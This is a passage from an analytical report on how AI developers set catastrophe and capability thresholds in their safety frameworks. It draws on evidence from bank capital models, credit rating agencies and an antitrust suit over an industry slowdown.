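| British National Risk Register, "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 dead | Tens of billions of pounds |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

If the companies had simply copied one another's definition of a catastrophe, these numbers would be closer. The ratio of damage to casualties also varies. California's law equates one casualty with $20 million of damage, xAI's framework equates one death with $10 million, and OpenAI's framework implies roughly $100 million per casualty (2,000 casualties against $200 billion, for example). It seems unlikely that either figure was calculated from the other in any of these documents. xAI published its framework in August 2025, a month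 before California's governor signed the law, and both use $1 billion. xAI could have taken that figure from the bill, which was already public, or chosen it independently because it is a round number.

OpenAI's biological threshold stayed almost word for word the same, although the compliance document covers disasters at least 20 times smaller. If OpenAI had calculated the threshold from the amount of harm, the smaller figure should normally have made it stricter.

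To see by how much, return to the 200 attackers who each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success per year. Suppose a company will let its model add at most one severe incident per 1,000 years. Suppose also that 20% of successful attacks kill more than 1,000 people and 90% kill more than 50. The rise it can allow in each attacker's yearly chance of success is

- if severe means more than 1,000 deaths: 0.001 / (200 × 0.2) = 2.5 in 100,000
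- if severe means more than 50 deaths: 0.001 / (200 × 0.9) ≈ 0.56 in 100,000.

"Meaningful counterfactual assistance" could describe either definition, although a model becomes dangerous under the first when it makes a novice 3.5 times as likely to succeed, and under the second at about 1.6 times.

OpenAI could defend using the same words in two ways, though its document makes neither argument. A company might reasonably tolerate small disasters more often than large ones, and in this example a tolerance 4.5 times as high would make the two thresholds equal. Any model that helps a novice make a known pathogen might also be too dangerous under both definitions. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" and that the new text applies parts of it to legal duties. The definition of a disaster evidently came from the law and the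 threshold from the company's existing rules, and OpenAI doesn't show how it reconciled them.

Law therefore explains much of the similarity in categories, definitions and timing, but far less of the similarity in thresholds. The thresholds in the compliance document predate the laws, and the laws drew on the early frameworks.

### How legal rules can discourage ambitious thresholds

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own published framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. That fine is small for the largest companies, but a lawsuit and the publicity around it might do more damage. Each promise a company adds is another it could be fined for breaking, so the fine gives it a reason to promise less in the framework it publishes to comply with the law.

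This may be one reason Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate document for regulators. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, just before the Californian law took effect. SaferAI scored Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* rather than the compliance framework because the policy was more comprehensive. If companies put their modest promises in the legal document and their ambitious ones elsewhere, the legal documents will converge on what the law requires, even if the companies disagree about the danger.

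The European Code also lets a developer rely on an earlier judgement. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, the developer can skip some of the assessment, including the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise expects. The reference model must have been through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must know it well enough to compare the two models and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests and have no known difference that would make it more dangerous.

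These conditions resemble the rule for medical devices and are much stricter than a general appeal to what competitors have released. The reference model will usually be the company's own, because a company rarely knows enough about a rival's. The exception for older models is the weak point, because those models may never have had a full assessment. If a developer misjudged such a model in 2024, the same mistake can carry over to later models of similar ability. The exception is of little use to companies at the frontier, though, because their new models generally do better on the tests.

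### Open agreement and the antitrust suit

Companies could also settle on common rules by talking to each other, and in September 2026 they began to do so in public. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Any new similarity between the three companies' rules since that summer could come from these conversations, so it is weaker evidence of herding.

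On 12 September, Amodei published an essay that called on the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that reduces the value of their subscriptions, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Stan points out that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements (*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026).

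The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next training run looks like the kind of choice they say they would allow, if Anthropic made it alone. The plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement as evidence of early coordination. In it, senior staff at several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. The statement is also direct testimony that competition, rather than disagreement about the danger, keeps some companies from slowing down.

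In American antitrust law, the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two companies watch each other and separately make the same choice, that alone isn't an agreement. A developer can therefore copy a threshold from a rival's framework with little legal risk, while two developers who met, compared their evidence and settled on a threshold together might have to defend themselves in court. Yet copying, the legally safer method, was less accurate in the earlier example of eleven companies. Copying in sequence led to the wrong threshold about 25% of the time, and pooling the evidence cut this to 8%.

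Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies could begin without waiting for an exemption. Some senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a "broad" exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations. *How to Govern the Pacing of the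 AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

The suspicion has some basis in history. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that the society couldn't justify suppressing competition by claiming that competition was unsafe. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a rather similar argument.

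The most common view among the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that the companies can manage without an antitrust exemption because ordinary law is adequate, though guidance from the authorities would help. The Chamber, a business lobby, gives neither the experts' names nor their number, so its report is more a collection of arguments than a survey. Under ordinary law, courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that shut out competitors. Another objected to any weighing of safety against competition, citing the engineers' case. At least one was willing to consider an exemption.

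Several experts suggested that the companies ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells them beforehand whether it would challenge a specific plan. This would suit an agreement on common tests or a minimum level of security much better than a general promise to slow down, because the companies could write down exactly what they meant to do. The antitrust authorities' general guidelines on cooperation between competitors date from 2000, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that the authorities are now updating them.

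In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That seems right at least for sharing evidence, because a company that publishes the results of a trial with novices and its estimate of the number of attackers hasn't agreed with anyone about when to release a model. In the eleven-company example, publishing the studies is enough to get the lower error rate, because each company can then count the results and choose its threshold alone.

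## Evidence from banks' capital models

Published risk estimates are useful to other companies only if they are honest, and a company has a reason to understate any risk that determines how much it must spend on safety. Large banks have had a similar incentive since the late 1990s, when regulators began letting them measure their own risks. Economists have since compared the banks' estimates with one another and with the banks' later losses.

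### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

A bank's capital is the money from its shareholders rather than from depositors and lenders. It absorbs losses, so more capital makes a bank safer, but it is expensive, and most banks would like to hold less. In 1988 an international committee of banking supervisors that meets in Basel agreed on the first rules tying capital to risk. The rules gave each kind of asset one of five fixed weights. Every loan to a company had a weight of 100%, which encouraged banks to lend to riskier companies because they paid more interest.

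The second set of rules, Basel II, let a bank use an internal model instead. The model estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much the borrower will owe at default and how much of that amount the bank will lose. A formula turns the estimates into a weight for each loan, and the bank needs capital worth at least 8% of the weighted total.

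Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, calculate that for an average American corporate loan, lowering the estimated chance of default from 1.5% to 0.8% cuts the weight from 90% to 75%. If the loan is for $100 million, the bank needs

- at 1.5%: $100 million × 90% × 8% = $7.2 million
- at 0.8%: $100 million × 75% × 8% = $6 million.

The borrower is the same, but the bank has freed $1.2 million, enough to support another $20 million of similar loans.

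Since 1998 banks have also been able to use internal models for the bonds, currencies and other assets they trade. These models estimate value at risk, the loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. A bank needs more capital if its value at risk is higher.

### Whether shared models make banks sell together

Some economists feared that value at risk would make banks herd. *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (Jorion 2007) sets out the argument, which the banker Avinash Persaud had made in 2000. When markets become more volatile, value at risk rises, and a bank must find more capital or sell some of its assets. If many banks sell the same assets, prices fall further and volatility rises again, which forces more sales.

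In a simple example, five banks each hold $10 billion of the same bonds and limit their value at risk to $200 million. In calm markets, value at risk is 2% of the holding, so each bank is at its limit. A shock then raises it to 2.5%. Each bank can now hold only $200 million / 0.025 = $8 billion, so together they sell $10 billion. If those sales push value at risk up to 3%, the banks must sell almost $7 billion more. If only one bank had held these bonds, it would have sold $2 billion at first, and the other four might have bought them.

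Keating, Shin and colleagues (2001) warned in *An Academic Response to Basel II* that the new rules would lead financial institutions to make the same investment decisions in a crisis. They also argued that value at risk can cause crashes that would not otherwise happen. Jon Danielsson, one of those colleagues, later developed the idea with Shin and Zigrand in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (2010). They describe a loop in which traders' beliefs about risk change their actions, which in turn change the risk. Persaud (2002), in *Liquidity Black Holes*, blamed the spread of similar risk systems for making short-term investment in developing countries more volatile.

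The five banks respond to prices and their own limits, not to one another's opinions, so their similar behavior has a common cause and would not quite be herding as defined here. AI developers could have the same problem if they relied on the same test. If a widely used set of biology questions missed a dangerous ability, several companies might simultaneously release models that lack safeguards against it, without any of them having copied another.

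The vicious circle requires banks to hold similar assets, and two studies suggest that American banks mostly didn't. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) uses confidential daily figures from six large banks for January 1998 to March 2000, which includes the turmoil after Russia's default in August 1998. The correlations between the banks' values at risk were negative as often as positive, even during the turmoil. Their daily trading profits were slightly correlated, mostly below 0.2, and the correlations were about twice as high over five-day periods.

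Jorion found that changes in 11 American banks' quarterly capital charges for trading risk were practically uncorrelated from 1998 to 2003, with an average correlation of −0.033. Only one of the 55 pairs of banks had a statistically significant correlation, while chance alone would produce about three. The banks' trading revenues, for which the data start in 1995, had an average correlation of 0.163.

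The correlation was well above that average, at 0.709, between the trading revenues of JP Morgan Chase and Bank of America, which together held more than two thirds of the 11 banks' trading assets. Jorion also acknowledges that the period was too short to study correlations in extreme conditions, which is when the vicious circle would matter.

The financial crisis soon provided such conditions. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found that large banks' estimates were very cautious before the crisis, but that losses during it exceeded the estimates too often and in clusters. Similar models could have caused this, but so could a shock large enough to make any model fail. *Model risk of risk models* finds that different risk models agree in calm markets and disagree much more in turbulent ones, which is some evidence against the fear of identical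 signals.

These studies are better evidence of whether banks would sell together than of whether they copied one another's methods. Value at risk depends on what a bank owns as well as how it measures risk, so the figures for two banks with identical models but different assets could be uncorrelated.

### The same borrowers at 32 banks

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reports an exercise that compared the methods of 32 large international banks by having them assess the same borrowers. The banks mostly agreed about which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how risky they were. These differences could move a reported capital ratio of 10% by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction. At the extremes, two banks with the same loans and the same capital could therefore report 8% and 12%, although most banks were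 closer together.

So the banks had not simply copied one another's numbers. They may still have learned similar methods, which would help explain why they ranked borrowers alike, but they could also have reached similar rankings independently, because a borrower's weakness shows in its accounts.

The banks' risk estimates differed most for governments and least for companies. The Basel Committee thinks the scarcity of defaults in the test portfolios may have contributed to the differences, because it left banks with little data. But the theory of imitation under uncertainty predicts that scarce data would make estimates more alike, because organisations copy one another most where they know least. Perhaps banks didn't copy because they couldn't easily see their rivals' estimates. AI developers publish their thresholds, so they have much more to copy. But they usually describe those thresholds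 in words rather than numbers, so they could agree on which models are more dangerous, as the banks did on which borrowers were riskier, and still disagree widely about how dangerous each model is.

Such comparisons, known as benchmarking, can themselves make banks more alike. The committee's chairman, Stefan Ingves, said that supervisors and banks were already using the banks' relative positions to improve consistency. Plosser and Santos warn that a bank that expects to be benchmarked may report what it thinks other banks believe instead of its own view. This is reputational herding, in which the bank is protecting its reputation with the supervisor.

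Questioning banks whose estimates differ from the rest could make the estimates worse. Suppose five banks put a borrower's chance of default at 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.7% and 1.5%, and the true figure is 1.2%. The supervisor asks the fifth bank why it is so far from the others, and the bank lowers its estimate to 0.7%. The estimates are now more consistent, but their average has fallen from 0.74% to 0.58%, further below the true figure. The 2013 exercise covered a single point in time, so it can't show whether this happened afterwards.

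### Estimates that suit the bank

Banks can honestly disagree about a borrower. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, studied American banks that had lent to the same borrower through the same loan. It links their disagreement to differences in models and private information as well as to incentives. Three other studies tried to isolate the effect of incentives.

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the gradual introduction of Basel II in Germany, where supervisors approved each bank's models one group of loans at a time. For several years, a bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose requirements didn't, and it reported estimates for both. A company might borrow from two banks when only one of them could hold less capital by rating it as safe. Both banks were estimating the company's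 chance of default, which is the same for all its loans.

For the same company in the same year, the estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they determined the bank's required capital. At a typical level of risk, this reduced the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. The data cover loans of at least €1.5 million from 45 banks up to 2012.

The gap remained when Behn and colleagues allowed for differences between banks in each year, so it can't be explained by some banks being optimistic about both kinds of loan. The banks also charged similar or higher interest on the loans they had rated as safer, so they seem to have known about the risk. The defaults eventually happened, and if the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

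Banks could have underestimated risk without anyone lying. When an existing loan came under the new rules, the bank's estimate of its risk didn't change significantly. The underestimation was worse for loans that banks made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. For example, a bank might take less trouble to record a bad impression of a company's managers.

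Plosser and Santos studied 14,870 large American loans that several banks had made jointly, using data on 15 banks from 2010 to 2013. They compared each bank's risk estimate with the median estimate for the same loan. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital reported less risk. When a bank's main capital ratio was 1 percentage point lower, its estimate of a borrower's chance of default was 0.07 percentage points lower, which is substantial when the median estimate is 0.7%.

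They considered several innocent explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Banks with little capital are less competent | Incompetence would make estimates inaccurate in both directions, but these were too low compared with other banks' |
| Some banks are always bolder than others | The pattern also appeared within the same bank over time, as its capital rose and fell |
| Banks with little capital join only the loans they think are safe | The pattern was even stronger among lead banks on new loans, which have other reasons to take part |

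The pattern was also stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less. The estimates from banks with little capital were worse at explaining the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that these banks left out things they knew about their borrowers.

The comparison with the median can't detect a bias that all the banks share. The German study could, because it had data on actual defaults. Comparing AI developers' frameworks with one another also can't detect a bias that all the developers share.

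*The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counts the days on which trading losses at 16 American, Canadian and European banks exceeded the bank's reported value at risk. A bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher value at risk, but its losses should still exceed it on only one day in 100, or 0.63 days in a quarter. The count therefore tests whether the bank estimated its risk honestly and competently, however much risk it took.

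| Period | Average days per quarter with excess losses |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

The average for the whole period was 0.54, which looks almost perfect but combines years of overly cautious estimates with a crisis in which the estimates were too low. The crisis caught all banks by surprise, so the researchers controlled for shocks common to all banks in a quarter and for each bank's usual record. They found that after a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded the estimate on 1.17 more days in the following quarter.

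Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules to test whether the banks that lost capital were underreporting risk or had models that coped badly with the crisis. A bank with up to four excess losses in a year avoids extra scrutiny, while a fifth brings closer supervision and can raise its capital requirement. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as banks just under it. A model is unlikely to become that much worse between the fourth excess loss and the fifth. The incentive to underreport does change there, because a bank over the threshold has already incurred much of the penalty for being caught. Sizova also found underreporting in a larger dataset.

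Banks' interests can also make them exaggerate risk. At four of the six banks that Berkowitz and O'Brien studied, the average value at risk was from 1.6 to more than 3 times as large as it should have been. One of Jorion's explanations is that these banks had capital to spare and preferred high figures to keep regulators away.

### Limiting what a bank can gain

The Basel Committee has since kept internal models but limited how much capital they can save. Under its "output floor", a bank's risk-weighted total can't be lower than 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. A bank whose only loan was the $100 million one in the earlier example, with a standard weight of 100%, would need at least

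$100 million × 72.5% × 8% = $5.8 million,

however safe its model made the borrower look. But it could still lower its estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% and save the full $1.2 million, because $6 million is above the floor. The floor therefore caps the benefit of a biased estimate without removing the bias. It also brings back some of the weakness of the 1988 rules, since a bank at the floor saves nothing by choosing a safer borrower.

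The floor is not yet fully in force in 2026. The European Union set it at 50% in 2025 and plans to raise it to 72.5% in 2030. In the United States, the banking agencies proposed a new package of capital rules on 19 March 2026, according to an article on Columbia Law School's blog.

Supervisors also examine the models themselves, and Beyer and Kund's *Severity over quantity* studies the extra capital they demand when they find flaws. The European Central Bank is letting banks change their models more quickly, but according to A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models*, the bank will cap any saving in capital until it has inspected the new model on site. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer that revised its tests and concluded that a model was safer than it had thought to keep most of the old safeguards until an outsider had checked the new tests.

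### How far the comparison with AI goes

The studies of banks make it more plausible that AI developers resemble one another because each company fits its risk estimates to what it can afford. The German banks could all arrive at estimates that were too low without copying one another, because they had the same reason to prefer low ones.

Among banks, the bias was larger where capital was short and outsiders could check less. Among AI developers, it would probably be largest when a model would be the first to cross a threshold and the safeguards aren't ready.

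The comparison is limited mainly because banks have losses to count. If a bank reports a 0.4% chance of default for 10,000 borrowers and the true chance is 0.5%, it will expect 40 defaults a year but see about 50. One such year could be bad luck. After five years there would be about 250 defaults instead of 200, which luck would rarely produce if defaults were independent. Recessions make defaults cluster, so in practice it takes longer to detect the error. In the earlier example of 200 would-be attackers, there was one successful attack in 500 years, which is too few to check an estimate this way.

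Banks also had supervisors who approved their models in advance, yet their estimates were still biased. No supervisor has to approve an AI developer's tests. On the other hand, a bank makes thousands of small estimates that nobody outside sees, while an AI developer makes a few large decisions that its staff, rivals and journalists can argue about.

AI researchers could still borrow the design of the German study, because its central comparison doesn't require any loans to have defaulted. Two developers, Alder and Birch, could each have their evaluators test both companies' models and a third model from another developer. Suppose the two teams agree about the third model, but Alder's team estimates that Alder's model makes a novice 1.5 times as likely to succeed with a biological weapon, while Birch's team estimates 2.5 times. If Birch's team gives the lower estimate for Birch's model, then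 each team is more lenient towards its own company's model or harsher towards its rival's, and the pattern can't be explained by one team simply being more optimistic than the other.

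## Evidence from credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, on a scale of about 20 notches with AAA at the top. The three largest are Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. The borrower, or the bank that arranges the deal, pays for the rating, and investors read it for free. Many sellers pay for two or three ratings of the same security because investors find agreement between agencies reassuring. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, calculate that a second AAA rating raised the price of a typical deal by about $1.5 million, three times the agency's fee. Because the agencies rate the same security and every rating change is dated, researchers can track how one agency responds to another.

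### Mortgage securities after 2007

The most detailed study of this kind is *Herding Behavior and Rating Convergence among Credit Rating Agencies* (Lugo, Croce and Faff, 2015). It covers securities made from American home loans, mostly to borrowers with poor credit. Banks bundled the loans and sold claims on the repayments in slices called tranches, with the lowest tranche taking the first losses. The sample contains 9,242 tranches that were issued before June 2007 and that at least one agency had downgraded or put on a watchlist by July 2011. The agencies had downgraded only 570 tranches of this type in the seven years before the crisis, which then forced them to reconsider thousands of similar securities at once.

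Lugo and colleagues expected Fitch to follow its rivals more than it led them, because it had about 15% of the market, compared with about 40% for each rival, and investors reacted less to its downgrades. To test this, they estimated the rate at which each agency downgraded tranches it had not yet downgraded, and how much that rate rose once a rival had downgraded them.

| Agency | After a downgrade by Moody's | After a downgrade by S&P | After a downgrade by Fitch |
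|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | – | +141% | +21% |
| S&P | +145% | – | +68% |
| Fitch | +59% | +64% | – |

If Moody's would normally downgrade 10 of 1,000 such tranches in a week, it would downgrade about 24 if S&P had already downgraded them, but only about 12 if Fitch had.

Fitch usually moved first. It downgraded before Moody's in 55% of the cases where both rated a tranche, and after Moody's in 38%. It downgraded before S&P in 64% and after S&P in 22%. Moody's hardly reacted to Fitch, however, so counting only who moved first would overstate Fitch's influence.

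The table shows Fitch and S&P affecting each other about equally, but the imbalance between them is clearer when watchlist warnings are counted along with downgrades. On that measure, a warning or downgrade by S&P raised Fitch's rate by 84% to 103%, while one by Fitch raised S&P's by 45% to 64%.

Existing disagreements had a similar effect. If Moody's had given a tranche a lower rating than Fitch before the crisis, Fitch downgraded it at a 32% higher rate. A lower rating from Fitch did not significantly affect the rate at which Moody's or S&P downgraded.

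The study looked at whether two agencies ended up with the same rating in July 2011, rather than modelling the size of each downgrade in notches. Fitch was more likely to come down to S&P's rating than the reverse. The two agencies' ratings matched about 27% of the time where Fitch's had initially been higher, compared with 14% where S&P's had been higher.

But influence on timing did not bring the ratings closer together. In June 2007, Moody's and S&P had identical ratings on 75% of the tranches they both rated. Four years later, only about 22% of those tranches still had identical ratings, and S&P's rating was usually higher where they differed. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Rating Alignment, Rating Shopping and Reputation of Credit Rating Agencies*, found that the two agencies' ratings were already diverging by early 2008. It attributes the divergence to agencies caring more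 about their own reputations in a crisis, when investors are checking their work.

### How the study handled common news

All three agencies faced the same fall in house prices, so many of their downgrades would have come close together even if no agency had influenced another. Lugo and colleagues controlled for each tranche's remaining cushion against losses in each month, and for the borrowers' credit scores, the interest on the loans, the year of issue and the original rating. They also allowed for agencies' tendency to downgrade securities from the same issuer together.

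These controls will have missed some news. But if that news reached all the agencies at once, it would not easily explain why Moody's reacted so much more to S&P than to Fitch. And if Moody's and S&P had received the news before Fitch, they should have downgraded before Fitch, but they usually didn't.

This argument does not separate mutual influence from similar methods. Before the crisis, Moody's and S&P each agreed with Fitch on only about 20% of the tranches they rated in common, far less often than they agreed with each other. Two agencies with similar methods will tend to draw the same conclusion from the same news at about the same time, which would appear as mutual influence in the model.

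Limited attention could also explain part of the result. No agency could review thousands of securities at once, so a downgrade by S&P may have led Moody's to review that tranche sooner. Moody's would then have taken its timing from a rival but its conclusion from its own evidence, which isn't herding as defined here. In *Rating Agencies and Information Efficiency*, Morkoetter, Stebler and Westerfeld (2015) studied 154,600 mortgage tranches and found that agencies put more effort into revising their ratings when several agencies had rated the same tranche. This is compatible with the limited-attention explanation, since an agency in a cascade would have less reason to make that effort.

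### Companies and governments

Which agency moves first depends on what is being rated. Moody's tended to downgrade mortgage tranches before S&P did, and Lugo and colleagues note that this matches what Güttler and Wahrenburg (2007) found for corporate bonds. S&P more often leads on government ratings.

*Do rating agencies exhibit herding behaviour?* (Chen, Matousek and colleagues, 2019) used monthly ratings of 35 countries to test whether a change by one agency helped predict a change by another the following month, after allowing for the second agency's own previous change. When the countries were pooled, every agency seemed to follow every other. But a further test showed that the countries were too different to pool, so the researchers repeated the analysis for each one.

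| Pair | Countries tested | Only the first leads | Only the second leads | Each follows the other | No leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P and Moody's | 23 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| S&P and Fitch | 28 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Fitch and Moody's | 24 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 |

In 11 of the 35 countries, no agency led any other, but Brazil was the only one of these with enough data to test all three pairs. Fitch led at least as often as Moody's, which counts somewhat against the theory that agencies follow the rival with the best reputation.

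The table summarises 150 tests, two for each pair of agencies in each country. At the usual significance level, chance alone would produce about four cases in which one agency seemed to follow another. Chen and colleagues found 43, so the overall pattern is real. But some of the apparent leaders will be due to chance, so the result for any single country deserves little weight.

The larger weakness is that their equations contain past ratings but no economic data. If a government's finances collapse and S&P notices a month before Moody's does, S&P will appear to lead even if Moody's never looks at S&P's ratings.

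*Herding Behavior between Rating Agencies* (Rieber and Schechinger, 2019) avoids the reflection problem by using the rotation of analysts within agencies. Some analysts are habitually more optimistic than others, so when an optimist takes over a company's file at S&P, the rating tends to rise even though nothing has happened to the company. The rotation affects one agency's rating without changing the other agencies' evidence. Among American and European companies rated between 1995 and 2016, a one-notch change caused in this way led other agencies to move their ratings by 0.4 notches on average. That is roughly half of the ordinary co-movement between agencies, so treating all co-movement as herding would overstate herding about twofold.

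Even this design doesn't fully isolate herding. A better rating can lower a company's borrowing costs and so make it slightly safer, and a rival agency that then raised its own rating would be responding to a real improvement. This effect seems unlikely to explain all 0.4 notches.

### When a rival is more lenient

Agencies also have a commercial reason to follow one another, since a seller who dislikes one agency's rating can go to another. Griffin and colleagues studied this in collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of bonds or loans sold in tranches. They obtained both Moody's and S&P's assumptions for 716 CDOs. The two agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying debts were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how strongly defaults would cluster differed by 57%. Yet in a larger set of CDOs, both agencies gave AAA ratings to 96%, by value,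 of the tranches that at least one of them rated AAA.

The agencies narrowed the gap by departing from their own models. When Moody's model allowed 10 percentage points more of a CDO to be AAA than S&P's model did, S&P added about 7 points to what its own model allowed. On a $1 billion deal, S&P would give its top rating to another $70 million of debt. When S&P's model allowed 10 points more, Moody's added about 3.5 points.

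S&P could do this without seeing Moody's files, because the banker arranging the deal could pass on selected hints. Griffin and colleagues also quote Eric Kolchinsky, a former team head at Moody's, who told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had been able to refuse just one particularly questionable deal. That deal's banker took it to another agency and still got two AAA ratings.

CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more downgrades, which suggests that the agencies were not departing from their models for good reasons, such as a skilled manager whom the model ignores. A one standard deviation increase in S&P's adjustment roughly doubled the odds of a larger downgrade by S&P, while the same increase for Moody's raised the odds by 32% to 42%. Where S&P had originally thought the underlying debts were riskier than Moody's did, it later downgraded more severely than Moody's.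 Both agencies seem to have returned to their original opinions after the securities were sold.

Investors who relied on agreement between the two agencies did badly. They accepted lower interest on CDOs rated by both agencies than on those rated by only one, but the CDOs rated by both were more likely to default.

The main objection is that fear of losing business doesn't explain why S&P also moved towards Moody's when S&P's own model was the more generous one. Griffin and colleagues suggest that bankers designed deals around Moody's model, which would keep the final size of the AAA tranche close to Moody's figure whichever model was more generous. They had to reconstruct Moody's results from its published method, and they acknowledge that they can't entirely rule out other interpretations.

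*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studies how corporate ratings changed as Fitch grew. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch's share grew more, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to the interest investors demanded.

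The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P put in the lower, "speculative" part of the scale were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those in the upper part. Where Fitch's share was high, they were 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn checked whether default was harder to predict anyway in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. They found that companies' accounts predicted default as well there as elsewhere. Fitch's growth was also unrelated to an industry's profits or its demand for debt. The result remains disputed because it is sensitive to how researchers control for differences between industries.

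An agency can also lose clients by being strict. In *First-mover disadvantage*, Kraemer, Klusak and Vu (2020) studied the ratings of 102 governments and found that when S&P downgraded a government before rival agencies did, each notch of the downgrade raised the probability of that government cancelling its contract with S&P by 2.4%. *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a 2007 memo in which Raymond McDaniel, the head of Moody's, complained that ratings quality "has surprisingly few friends". He wrote that issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades.

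Supervision may reduce rating inflation. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that DBRS, a smaller agency, was relatively lenient with governments as it tried to expand, but that pressure from regulators weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

### How AI developers differ from rating agencies

An AI developer rates its own product on a scale it wrote, so it doesn't have to shop for a lenient rater. An agency that inflates a rating earns a fee, while a developer that finds its model below a threshold can sell it with fewer restrictions, which may be worth far more. But a developer also has more to lose from a mistake than an agency does. Investors bore most of the losses on bad CDOs, while a developer whose model caused a disaster could face lawsuits and lose its business.

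The first developer to declare that its model has crossed a capability threshold also has no client to offend. Its customers may dislike the new safeguards, but they learn from the declaration that the model is unusually capable. The developer therefore probably faces a weaker penalty for going first than S&P does.

No two developers formally rate the same model. Moody's and S&P did rate the same CDOs, so any disagreement had to come from the agencies. Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI later did so for ChatGPT agent, but the models differed as well as the companies, so it's impossible to tell from these two decisions which company was stricter.

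There are also very few crossings to study. Lugo and colleagues had about 18,000 first downgrades, while developers made only eight notable declarations about thresholds and dangerous abilities between May 2025 and September 2026. A standard formula gives the number of events a researcher needs for an 80% chance of detecting an influence, if a rival has already acted in half of the cases:

- for an effect as large as S&P's on Moody's: 7.85 / (0.25 × 0.879²) ≈ 41
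- for an effect as small as Fitch's on Moody's: 7.85 / (0.25 × 0.189²) ≈ 879.

The numbers being squared are the natural logarithms of 2.41 and 1.21, the factors by which the rate of downgrades rose. At the recent pace, developers would take about seven years to produce 41 declarations and would have rewritten their frameworks many times by then.

Finally, Becker and Milbourn could check S&P's ratings against defaults within three years, whereas nothing comparable exists for AI thresholds.

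### Applying several thresholds to one model

Outside evaluators could supply the missing comparison by testing the same model against every company's threshold. Suppose they test four models, measure how much each improves a novice's chance of making a biological weapon, and apply the written thresholds of three fictional companies to the results.

| Novice's chance of success | Alder's threshold | Birch's threshold | Cedar's threshold |
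|---|---|---|---|
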